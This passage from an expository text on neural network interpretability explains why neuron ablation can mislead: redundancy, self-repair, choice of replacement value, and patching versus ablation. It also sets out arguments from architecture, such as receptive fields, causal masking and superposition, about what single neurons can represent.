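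These results refute the general claim that an image classifier needs highly class-selective units to perform well. They are weaker evidence about any particular unit in an ordinary network. The drop of 15 points on bedrooms shows that Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet uses its bed unit, even though a network can learn to recognise bedrooms without a selective unit. As with the earlier study by Morcos and colleagues, the penalty targets preferences for classes, so the results don't show whether networks need units for curves or fur.

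### Which denials the results support

When an ablation leaves the score unchanged, the safest conclusion is that the neuron is not necessary for that score on those inputs. Both dog-head neurons in the two-neuron example are unnecessary in this sense, even though both are perfect detectors.

If a classifier trained without a neuron does just as well as one trained with it, that neuron is not the only carrier of the information. Donnelly and Roegiest showed this for the sentiment neuron. Their result refutes the claim that the model keeps its information about sentiment in one place, but the neuron could still track sentiment as closely as Radford and colleagues reported.

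A single null result is not enough to conclude that the network doesn't use the neuron for a task. The neuron must also be active on the inputs, the score must be sensitive to the relevant classes, and removing the neuron must make no difference even after its possible substitutes are removed. Even then, the conclusion applies only to that task. The sentiment neuron could be useless for sorting film reviews and still affect how the model writes them.

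None of these conclusions means that the neuron doesn't represent the feature, because none concerns what the neuron responds to. Ablation can help with that question when it reduces accuracy on inputs other than the expected ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) recommends predicting beforehand which inputs the network should do worse on. For example, removing a curve-selective neuron should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity for curves. The paper also suggests comparing this with the damage from removing a combination of neurons that represents curves, to see which the network relies on more.

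A similar test could be run on the bed unit. If it detects beds, removing it should harm recognition of bedrooms much more in photos that show the bed than in photos taken from the bed towards the door. If removing it harmed both equally, the unit would be contributing information about something other than beds, perhaps wallpaper or bedside lamps. That result would count against the label "bed" even though the ablation had a large effect.

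## Why an ablation can give the wrong answer

An ablation can leave the output unchanged even if the network uses the removed neuron. It can also damage the output for reasons unrelated to the feature under test.

### When either of two neurons is enough

Suppose that neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 when a dog head is present and 0 otherwise, and that the logit for "dog" is

4 × min(1, a + b),

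where a and b are their activations. One active neuron is enough to raise the logit to its maximum. On a picture of a dog, the logit is:

| | B intact | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| **A intact** | 4 | 4 |
| **A removed** | 4 | 0 |

Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit to 0. In the previous section's example, where the two contributions added up, a finer score than accuracy revealed the effect of removing each neuron. No score can reveal it here, because the output is identical after either single removal. The interaction, which is the effect of removing both neurons minus the sum of the single effects, is 4 − (0 + 0) = 4. It would be zero if the contributions added up.

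A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, so testing all of them takes a lot of compute. A critic who cares only about neuron A has to test just the 511 pairs that include it, but would still miss A's effect if a third neuron did the same job, because that neuron would remain after A and B were removed. One fix is to remove every neuron that might carry the feature and then restore only A. If the logit returns from 0 to 4, A alone is enough to produce it.

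### Self-repair

ReLU neurons can produce exactly this behaviour, because

min(1, a + b) = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1).

Neuron C fires only when neurons A and B are both active. On a picture of a dog, A and B each add 4 to the logit and C subtracts 4. Removing A takes away its 4 but also stops C from firing, which takes away the −4, so the logit stays the same.

A's direct effect is what it adds to the logit itself, here 4. Its total effect is the change in the logit after all later neurons have responded to the ablation, here 0. In real networks the response usually makes up for only part of the loss. Suppose a neuron directly adds 1.0 to a logit and that, after its removal, later components add 0.7 more than they did before. The experimenter then observes a loss of

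1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The restored 0.7 is self-repair. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding all later components at their activations from the intact run, which gives a loss of 1.0. The 0.3 figure correctly measures how much the output depends on the neuron's presence, but it understates how much the neuron contributes in the intact network.

Researchers first studied this self-repair in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from earlier words to the current one. Given a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this prediction largely to three "name-mover" heads, and found backup heads that contribute more when the name movers are removed. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that whole layers compensate for each other in a larger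 model, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports how removing the name movers changes the margin, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

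The rise doesn't prove that the backups prevented the loss, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their activations from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other heads made up for some of the difference.

### Finding the substitutes

Gong and colleagues proved that some backups are undetectable in the intact network, at least by measurements of one component at a time. In their construction, the logit depends on

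q + (1 − q)b,

where b is the activation of the backup. The value q is 1 while the main components are present and 0 once they are gone. In the intact network b has a coefficient of zero, so changing it has no effect. A backup with an activation of 1 therefore looks exactly like a useless component with an activation of 1. Their activations, gradients and single-ablation effects are all the same. After the main components are gone, removing the backup costs a full unit and removing the useless component still costs nothing.

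Their method follows from this. They ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once with the main components already removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows:

growth = effect with the main components removed − effect with them present.

Neuron B in the dog example has an effect of 0 on the logit while A is present and 4 once A is removed. Gong and colleagues apply the same principle with a squared measure of the change in all the logits. Their ranking of 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small had an AUROC of 0.941 for identifying the eight known backups. Ranking by ordinary single ablation gave 0.603, not much better than chance.

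To check whether any damage of this size would have made the same heads look important, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal shifted the output. When they removed these sets instead, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

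The method's AUROC of 0.941 overstates its reliability, because only four of the eight known backups were among the eight heads it ranked highest. Growth correlated with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on other mechanisms and prompts, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also has to start from the right main components. If any one of three neurons is enough for a feature, removing one leaves the other two as backups for each other, and neither shows any growth.

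### Does anything switch on?

In the dog example, neuron C subtracts 4 until the ablation of A stops it. Words like "backup" and "repair" are misleading here because they suggest that components lie idle until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what researchers have called self-repair works the way neuron C does.

A plain ablation compares only two states, intact and removed, so it can't show whether a component switches on at some point or responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked whether each was true. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the model's lead for the right answer. They then set the core to values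 between its activations on the given statement and on the partner statement, and sometimes beyond.

They describe each value by a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. For each later component r, they measured how much it contributed to the right answer at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

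contribution = own + γλ.

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Neuron C is a counterweight to A. When B is active, C's activation equals a, so lowering A from 1 to 0.5 would raise C's contribution from −4 to −2.

Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The contribution of one counterweight in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, went from −2.1 to +3.9 over the doses tested. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Language models rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so removing one contribution can magnify the others. Rushing and Nanda had credited this renormalisation with part of self-repair,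 but in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, it accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response.

This is good evidence against sudden switching in these models on this task, but weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, because other smooth curves through the three fitted doses would predict similar values in between. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components because their output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. They also tested their account on GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all seven as counterweights. They don't rule out components that contribute nothing until an ablation activates them. The name-mover results fit a gradual response, since the backups already contributed in the intact network and contributed more as Gong and colleagues removed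 one, two and then three name movers.

Whichever account is right, a small total effect doesn't show that a neuron contributes little in the intact network. Many counterweights had no effect on the answer in the intact model, or even pushed against the right one. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that they are unrelated to truth, even though their contributions depend on the truth signal in the core.

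### The value that replaces the activation

So far, removing a neuron has meant setting it to zero. Zero is a harmless choice for neurons A and B, whose activation is 0 whenever no dog head is present. Many neurons never rest at zero. Take one with an activation of 4 on ordinary inputs and 5 when feature X is present. If X is rare, the neuron's average is also about 4. The common replacement values then make very different changes:

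| Replacement | X present | X absent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| The neuron's average (mean ablation) | 5 → 4 | no change |
| Its value on another input (resample ablation) | usually 5 → 4 | usually no change |

Suppose a neuron's activation, a, is 4 when X is absent and 5 when X is present. Zeroing the neuron when X is present removes all five units, but only one of them concerns X. The other four are a constant that later layers have received on every input. If a later neuron computes ReLU(4.5 − a), its activation is normally 0.5 when X is absent and 0 when X is present, but the ablation raises it to 4.5, nine times its usual maximum. The rest of the network never encountered this value in training, so the resulting damage may have nothing to do with X.

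The dose introduced by Ahmad and colleagues puts all three methods on one scale. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on a pair of inputs, and Δ is its activation on the partner input minus its activation on the given one, then replacing the activation by v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

For an input with X, m is 4.5 and Δ is 4 − 5 = −1. Mean ablation gives 2 × (4.5 − 4) / −1 = −1, the same as switching X off. Zero ablation gives −9. In their experiments the straight lines already stopped fitting beyond −1, so nobody could predict the effect of zeroing this neuron from its response to X.

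Mean ablation can go wrong too. In the experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, its dose reached 5.1 in size on some pairs, because the neuron's two activations were close together and the average lay well outside them. Mean ablation can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the half of the inputs that contain X and 3 on the rest, and later layers treat anything above 3.5 as a sign of X. Replacing the activation with the average, 4, changes nothing on inputs with X, but makes the network act as if X were present on inputs without it. A critic who tested only inputs with X would report a null result for a neuron that the network depends on.

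Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another input. That value really occurs, but the effect of the ablation depends on which input it comes from. If half of the inputs contain X, about half of the replacements on inputs with X come from other inputs with X and do almost nothing. The average effect is then about half of what the experimenter would find by always taking the replacement from an input without X.

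The choice can decide whether a component seems to matter at all, as a 2026 experiment on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B illustrates. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer and picked out a dictionary feature that fires when a word or phrase repeats. To find which attention head drives it, the experimenter ablated the heads of that layer one at a time. The feature's activation changed as follows:

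| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature, but mean-ablating head 3, or any other head, does not lower it. Head 3 may supply a constant that the feature needs, much like the four units above. But the averages came from test sequences that all contained a repetition, so they may have preserved part of the heads' usual response to repetition. The mean-ablation result therefore weakens the claim that head 3 drives the feature but doesn't rule it out. Ablating head 6 lowered another feature by about 30 per cent under both methods, which is much better evidence of a link. The experiment covered a single layer and did not include resampling.

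Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values on a larger scale. They ablated a random half of the neurons in the attention layers of four models. The intact Mistral 7B, a language model, predicted the next token correctly 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy afterwards was:

| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The neuron's most common value | 51 per cent |
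| The neuron's average | 50 per cent |
| Zero | 48 per cent |
| Values from random or generated text | 18 to 27 per cent |

Replacing a neuron's activation with any constant removes all the information in it, so the differences between the first three rows come from how much each constant disrupts the rest of the network. The damage in the last row is much larger partly because values from another text give later layers information about the wrong text. This version of resampling was also unusually harsh, since the other texts were random characters, random tokens or text written by a language model. How much the replacement value matters depends on the model. In an image classifier, the three constants did about equally well, and resampling was only moderately worse.

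### When patching and ablation must disagree

Instead of removing an activation, researchers often copy it in from another input, which they call activation patching. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out when this must disagree with an ablation that edits the network's weights. His model is a score to which each component adds its activation times a fixed weight β. The sign of the score decides the answer. Suppose a component's activation is α on the input under test and α′ on the input that supplies the patch. Then

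patching changes the score by β(α′ − α),

ablation changes the score by −βα.

Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two inputs, while ablation measures its whole contribution on one of them. Their formulas differ by βα′, so the results agree only if α′ or β is zero. For the neuron whose activation is 4 without X and 5 with it, patching in the value from an input without X changes the activation by 1, and ablation changes it by 5.

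Ablation doesn't always have the larger effect. Khemais constructs a case in which every single patch reverses the answer and no single ablation does. With two components and β = 1 for both, it looks like this:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input that supplies the patch | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input under test | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Test input with component 1 patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
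| Test input with component 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Someone who used only patching would conclude that component 1 controls the answer, while someone who used only ablation would conclude that the network can do without it. Both are true, because component 1 is sufficient to change the answer but not necessary for keeping it. The network in this example has no self-repair, so a small ablation effect alongside a large patching effect doesn't prove that a network repairs itself.

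The two methods disagree because they leave the neuron with different values, not because one edits activations and the other edits weights. Khemais proves that removing a component through its output weights has exactly the same effect on the network as making the corresponding change to its activation and recomputing everything later. For a single neuron, setting all its outgoing weights to zero is the same as zero ablation.

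The formulas assume that changing one component does not change the others. This is false in real transformers, where the input to a layer's neurons includes the output of the same layer's attention heads. Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task and found that the simple model predicted the effect of an ablation less accurately when this interaction was stronger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations.

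### Damage that has nothing to do with the feature

Even a sensible replacement value changes the sum that later layers receive, and some places in a network may be fragile to any change of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control for this. They studied whole blocks of image classifiers, each of which adds a list of numbers to the residual stream. Suppose that replacing a block's output by its average changes three of these numbers by 3, −1 and 2. The control changes them by the same amounts in a different order, such as 2, 3 and −1. The change has the same size and enters at the same point, but no longer matches what the block computed. The difference in damage,

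content effect = accuracy with the control − accuracy with the real ablation,

shows how much of the damage comes from losing what the block computed.

In MambaVision-T, a network that combines attention with another way of passing information between parts of an image, the real ablations were hardly worse than their controls. Removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the average content effect was between −0.044 and +0.016 points. The test can detect content, because in DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, some real ablations were up to 4.2 points worse than their controls. Without the control, a reader would have taken the whole drop in MambaVision-T's accuracy as evidence about what its blocks compute.

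The same control is possible for a single neuron. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so an experimenter can shuffle the list and apply a change of the same size as the ablation. If the shuffled change harms recognition of dogs as much as the real ablation does, the harm is not evidence that the neuron carries information about dog heads.

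In tests on MambaVision-T, removing all blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone, far more than the matching controls. A researcher who relied on the single ablations would have missed most of the blocks' combined effect.

Polysemantic neurons cause another kind of false effect. The neuron described earlier has an activation of 6 on Arabic text and 10 on Korean. An experimenter who thinks of it as an Arabic detector could set it to zero and mistake damage that occurred entirely on Korean for damage on Arabic. Scoring the languages separately usually solves this, but not if both appear in the same input, as in a bilingual dictionary.

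Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, ablate only part of a neuron's range. They record the neuron's activation on many examples of a concept, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and intervene only when the activation lies between

μ − τσ and μ + τσ,

where τ controls the width. For Arabic, with μ = 6, σ = 0.5 and τ = 2, this range runs from 5 to 7, so the ablation leaves the activations around 10 alone. In tests on several language models, the method did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than ablating whole neurons. On a Llama model, the improvement was 14 points.

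The improvement shows that ablating a whole neuron can affect several concepts at once. It doesn't show how cleanly the activation ranges separate those concepts, because ablating the neuron on fewer inputs would do less damage even if the inputs were chosen at random. A fair comparison would need a control that ablates the neuron equally often, but on random inputs. The method also depends on the concepts having different ranges, and Haider and colleagues found considerable overlap in early layers. If Arabic and Korean both produced activations around 6, ablating that range would affect both.

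### What makes a null result informative

Suppose a critic ablates a neuron in an image classifier, sees no change, and wants to claim that the classifier doesn't use the neuron to recognise dog heads. The critic first has to show that the classifier relies on dog heads for the task. One way is to edit the heads out of the photographs and measure how far the correct breed's lead over other answers falls. If the lead falls by 2.0 logits, the critic can compare the neuron's effect with that figure. If it doesn't fall, perhaps because the classifier recognises the breeds by their coats, the ablation can't show whether the neuron is used to recognise dog heads.

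The critic also has to report the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Suppose the change in the lead after the ablation has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across photographs. With 400 photographs, the standard error of the average change is 0.5 / √400 = 0.025. A test at the usual 5 per cent significance level detects an effect of about 2.8 standard errors four times out of five, so the smallest effect it can reliably detect is about 0.07 logits, or 3.5 per cent of the network's 2.0-logit response to dog heads. With 16 photographs, the smallest would be about 0.35 logits, so the test could easily miss a neuron that accounts for a sixth of that response.

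An ablation that finds no effect may have missed one large enough to matter. Kousar and Zia therefore chose a margin of 0.10 percentage points before their main runs, and treated real and control damage as equal only if the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference lay within that margin. They note that a fixed margin makes it easy to find no content effect in a network whose blocks do little damage anyway. Setting the margin as a share of a known effect, such as the 2.0 logits, avoids this problem.

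The result should also hold for several replacement values, on photographs with and without dog heads. If setting the activation to zero harms the network's performance but replacing it with its value on a photograph without a dog does not, the network may need the neuron's usual level of activation without using its response to dogs. If no replacement has an effect, the critic should make a change of the same size to a neuron that is known to matter for recognizing dogs. If that has no effect either, the test is too weak.

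Redundancy and self-repair could still be hiding the neuron's contribution. The critic can test for self-repair by holding later components at the activations they had in the intact network. To test for redundancy, the critic can ablate the neuron and look for substitutes, which are other neurons whose ablation now does more damage. The critic can then restore the neuron, ablate the substitutes, and measure the effect of ablating the neuron as well. If the effect is still less than 0.07 logits, the case against the neuron representing the feature is much stronger, at least for these photographs. But if ablating the neuron now lowers the output by 0.6 logits, the network can use it to recognise dogs, and the substitutes caused the first null result.

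## What the architecture alone can rule out

Recordings, constructed inputs and ablations all involve running the network on particular inputs, so an untried input could still overturn the result. Some negative claims avoid this weakness because they follow from the network's architecture. If a neuron never receives the information needed to compute a property, or can't compute the property from what it receives, it doesn't detect that property on any input.

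### The patch that an image neuron receives

A neuron in an image model receives input only from the pixels in its receptive field. If two pictures match there, the neuron has the same activation on both, so a feature that depends on pixels outside the receptive field can appear or disappear without affecting the neuron.

The size of the patch depends on the width k of each layer's filter and on its stride s, which is how many positions the filter moves between one application and the next. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, give this rule for the width r at layer l:

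r_l = r_{l−1} + (k_l − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_{l−1}, with r₀ = 1.

A filter of width k covers k − 1 more positions than a filter of width 1, and multiplying by the earlier strides converts those positions into pixels. In AlexNet, some of the convolutional layers, which contain the neurons, have a pooling layer after them, which keeps the largest value in each small window. The first four layers give:

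| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 |
| First pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 |
| Second convolutional | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 |
| Second pooling | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 |

Three more convolutional layers and a last pooling layer widen the receptive field to 195 pixels. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) reports the same figure. Small design changes can alter these widths. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists 47 pixels instead of 51 for the second convolutional layer of an AlexNet variant, which is consistent with a pooling window of width 2.

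AlexNet's input images are about 227 pixels wide, so a dog's head could be 120 pixels across. None of the 256 filters in the second convolutional layer can detect a complete head of that size, because each activation depends on only a 51 by 51 pixel patch and would be the same if the rest of the head were missing. Any of these filters may still correlate with heads, as an eye detector would.

The argument applies to a neuron at one position. Researchers often record a filter's largest activation over all positions, which depends on the whole picture but reflects only the patch that activates the filter most. It therefore can't show whether an eye on the left and an ear on the right belong to the same head.

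In InceptionV1, the rule gives a maximum receptive field of 91 pixels for layer 3b and 235 for layer 4b. The curve neuron 3b:379 therefore can't detect a complete clock face 150 pixels wide, although a smaller one would fit in its receptive field. The argument doesn't help with the supposed dog-head neuron 4b:409, because the network's images are only 224 pixels wide. Receptive fields are even larger in later networks. Araujo and colleagues calculate 483 pixels for the final layer of ResNet-50 and 1,311 for that of Inception v3, so neurons there can receive the entire image.

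The calculated patch is an upper limit, and most of a neuron's response usually comes from a smaller area. Araujo and colleagues explain that pixels near the centre can influence the neuron by more paths than pixels near the edge. With two layers of filters three positions wide, for example, the patch is five pixels wide, and the middle pixel reaches the neuron by three paths while each outermost pixel reaches it by only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, find that influence follows a bell curve that fills only a fraction of the patch. They call this smaller area the effective receptive field, a name that Le and Borji use for the whole patch.

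Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the area that matters in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. They covered small squares of each picture, about 5,000 positions in all, and recorded how much each square changed a unit's activation. In the last pooling layer, the area that mattered was on average 72 pixels wide, which is about 14 per cent of the area of the calculated patch, 195 pixels wide. This is a good reason to doubt that a typical unit there detects objects 150 pixels wide. It doesn't prove that none does, because the measurement depends on the pictures tested and the sizes varied considerably between units.

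### Words that come later

Most language models that write text use a causal mask. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of information from different positions, and the mask sets the weights of all later positions to zero. The neurons then process each position separately, so the first layer's output at the fifth word depends only on the first five words. Each later layer uses the same mask and builds on the previous layer's output, so its output at the fifth word also depends only on those five words.

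The causal mask hides later words, so at "bank" every neuron has the same activation in "The bank was steep and muddy" as in "The bank was closed on Sunday". No neuron can indicate at that word which kind of bank is meant. The same neuron may well indicate it at "muddy", because by then the model has received the necessary words. Anyone who uses the mask to show that a neuron does not represent a feature therefore has to specify the position as well as the neuron.

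A neuron can still correlate with later words that it never receives. After "We rowed to the", a neuron that fires at "bank" might predict later mentions of mud and reeds quite well. Such correlations are common because the model is trained to predict the next word, but their accuracy is limited. Suppose that 20 per cent of the texts that open with "The bank was" are about rivers. The neuron has only one activation for this opening, so anyone who uses it to guess the meaning of "bank" must make the same guess every time and will be wrong in at least 20 per cent of cases. If recorded activations appear to do better, the experimenter has probably matched them to the wrong words.

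When the model writes the text itself, a neuron can also correlate with later words because it helped to choose them. Fixing the sentiment neuron at 1 made Radford and colleagues' model write mostly positive reviews, although the neuron receives no characters that the model hasn't written yet. A neuron can influence later words even though the mask prevents them from influencing it. The argument also doesn't apply to BERT, which has no such mask and attends to words on both sides.

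### What one neuron can compute

A neuron may receive everything it needs and still be unable to combine it. Let x₁ be 1 when one feature is present and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ do the same for another feature. Suppose that a ReLU neuron with the pre-activation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b fires when exactly one of the two features is present. Then:

1. It is silent when neither is present, so b ≤ 0.
2. It fires when only the first is present, so w₁ + b > 0.
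3. It fires when only the second is present, so w₂ + b > 0.
4. Adding lines 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and because b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 as well. So the neuron also fires when both are present, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof holds for any weights, so it doesn't require inspecting the trained network. Raising the threshold for counting the neuron as firing doesn't change the result, because it has the same effect as lowering b. By similar reasoning, the neuron can't signal "exactly one" by staying silent in those two cases and firing in the others.

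A single neuron with two inputs can produce 14 of the 16 possible patterns of firing and silence, all except XOR and XNOR. With three inputs it can produce 104 of 256, and with four inputs 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3 per cent. Most of the patterns it can't produce are arbitrary, however, so these shares can't be used to estimate how many of the features that researchers care about a neuron can detect.

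A neuron can get around the proof if an earlier layer supplies the missing combination. Let an earlier neuron compute c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both features are present. A later neuron can then compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2c):

| First feature | Second feature | c | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The later neuron fires for exactly one feature because it has a third input, c. To rule this out, a critic would have to show that nothing like c reaches the neuron. This is easy in the first layer, where the only inputs are pixels or words. Deeper in the network, it usually requires looking at the trained weights.

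The proof also doesn't help in practice if the two features never occur together. Suppose x₁ stands for Arabic script and x₂ for Korean script, and every token belongs to at most one script. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) fires when at least one feature is present, but on every token the model can receive, that is the same as exactly one being present. If the features do occur together, even very rarely, we can tell the two descriptions apart by constructing an input with both.

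Many current language models escape the proof altogether. Their neurons are gated, which means that each multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a smooth function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe the version in Llama 3, where the activation is

g × σ(g) × u,

with g and u as the two sums and σ as an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Let both sums be x₁ − x₂. The activation is then 0 when the features are both absent or both present, about 0.73 when only the first is present, and about 0.27 when only the second is. One gated neuron can therefore do what no ReLU neuron can, so a critic has to check the type of neuron before using the proof.

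### More features than neurons

Counting can show that some features have no neuron of their own. If a layer has N neurons and represents M features, and each neuron belongs to at most one feature, then at least M − N features have no neuron of their own. Bricken and colleagues' main experiment had 512 neurons and 4,096 dictionary features, so at least 3,584 features, or seven in eight, lacked one.

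The count doesn't identify which features lack a neuron. Arabic script could have been one of the 512 possible exceptions, so Bricken and colleagues had to search the neurons one by one. The count also depends heavily on M, the number of features the network represents, which no one has measured. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features for the same layer. If M is 512, there are enough neurons for every feature, but if it is 131,072, more than 99 per cent of features must lack one. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several narrower ones, which increases M even if the network represents nothing more.

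The argument that M exceeds N relies on superposition. For example, four neurons form six different pairs, so a layer could represent six features by making a different pair fire for each one. Each neuron would then help represent three features, and no feature would have a neuron of its own. Later layers could tell which feature is present from which pair fires.

This code fails when several features are present at once. If one feature uses neurons 1 and 2 and another uses neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons fire when both features are present. The same four fire when the features present are the one that uses neurons 1 and 3 and the one that uses neurons 2 and 4. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the six features is independently present in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.15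 per cent of inputs. If each is present in 30 per cent, two or more occur together in 58 per cent.

The argument for superposition mainly assumes that the network benefits from representing more features than it has neurons, and that those features are sparse enough for mix-ups to be rare. Bricken and colleagues report that training small networks can produce superposition when the useful features are sparse. This makes superposition plausible in language models, since most topics, names and scripts are absent from any given sentence, but it doesn't show that a particular feature is in superposition.

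Nor does avoiding superposition guarantee that a neuron detects a single feature. Bricken and colleagues consider a neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts correctly when A is present and has to guess among three words otherwise, so its average loss is

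¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two equally likely words to choose between, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The count already implied that at least three of the four features would lack a neuron of their own, but here all four do. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time and still found polysemantic neurons.

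### Sparse circuits made of neurons

Researchers have often taken superposition as a reason to study dictionary features instead of neurons. If the network spreads each feature over many neurons, an explanation in terms of neurons should need far more parts than one in terms of dictionary features. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "The parents are".

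They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, kept the units with the largest contributions, and mean-ablated all the others. They did the same with dictionary features. To score the remaining circuit, they calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's lead − baseline lead) / (full model's lead − baseline lead),

where the lead is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, and the baseline has every unit at its average. If the full model's lead is 5, the baseline's is 1 and the circuit's is 4.6, the faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9. They also removed the circuit from the full model to check that little of the lead remained.

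When researchers estimated contributions with an established method, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features. A newer method closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. The earlier gap was therefore partly due to how researchers selected the neurons. In experiments on two Gemma 2 models, neurons also approached or matched dictionary features.

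Arora and colleagues also found that circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers that a layer of neurons adds to the residual stream. They suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If we rotated the activations so that each new number mixed many neurons, applying the function would give a different result. No such function acts on the separate numbers in the residual stream, so the architecture gives us less reason to expect features to line up with them. This makes single neurons better candidates for features than single numbers in the residual stream, but it doesn't guarantee that any neuron represents a feature.

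These results weaken the practical case for abandoning neurons, but they are compatible with the counting argument. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so 200 neurons are less than 0.05 per cent of the total. If verb agreement depended on ten features, each spread over 20 neurons, the circuit would still have only 200 neurons. A sparse circuit shows that few neurons matter for one task, but each of them could still have several functions, and many could take part in other tasks. The benchmark also consists of simple sentences built from templates, and a feature as common as singular or plural may be more likely than most to have its own neurons.

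Some single neurons have large effects. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied one neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The counting argument doesn't rule out such a neuron, since up to 458,752 features could each have one. Superposition alone therefore doesn't show that this neuron has no specific role.

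### The actress and the hundred pictures

Neuroscientists have used a related argument about probability in a dispute over "grandmother cells", hypothetical brain cells that each represent a single person or thing. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and found some cells that responded to very different pictures of the same person. One became famous as the "Jennifer Aniston cell", which sounds like the kind of cell that the grandmother hypothesis predicts.

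But a recording session can include only a small share of the people and things a patient knows. Suppose that a patient knows 10,000 of them, that a session tests 100 chosen at random, and that a cell responds to just one of the 100. How likely this outcome is depends on how many of the 10,000 would excite the cell:

| Things that excite the cell | Share of the 10,000 | Chance of exactly one response among 100 pictures |
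|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 300 | 3% | 15% |

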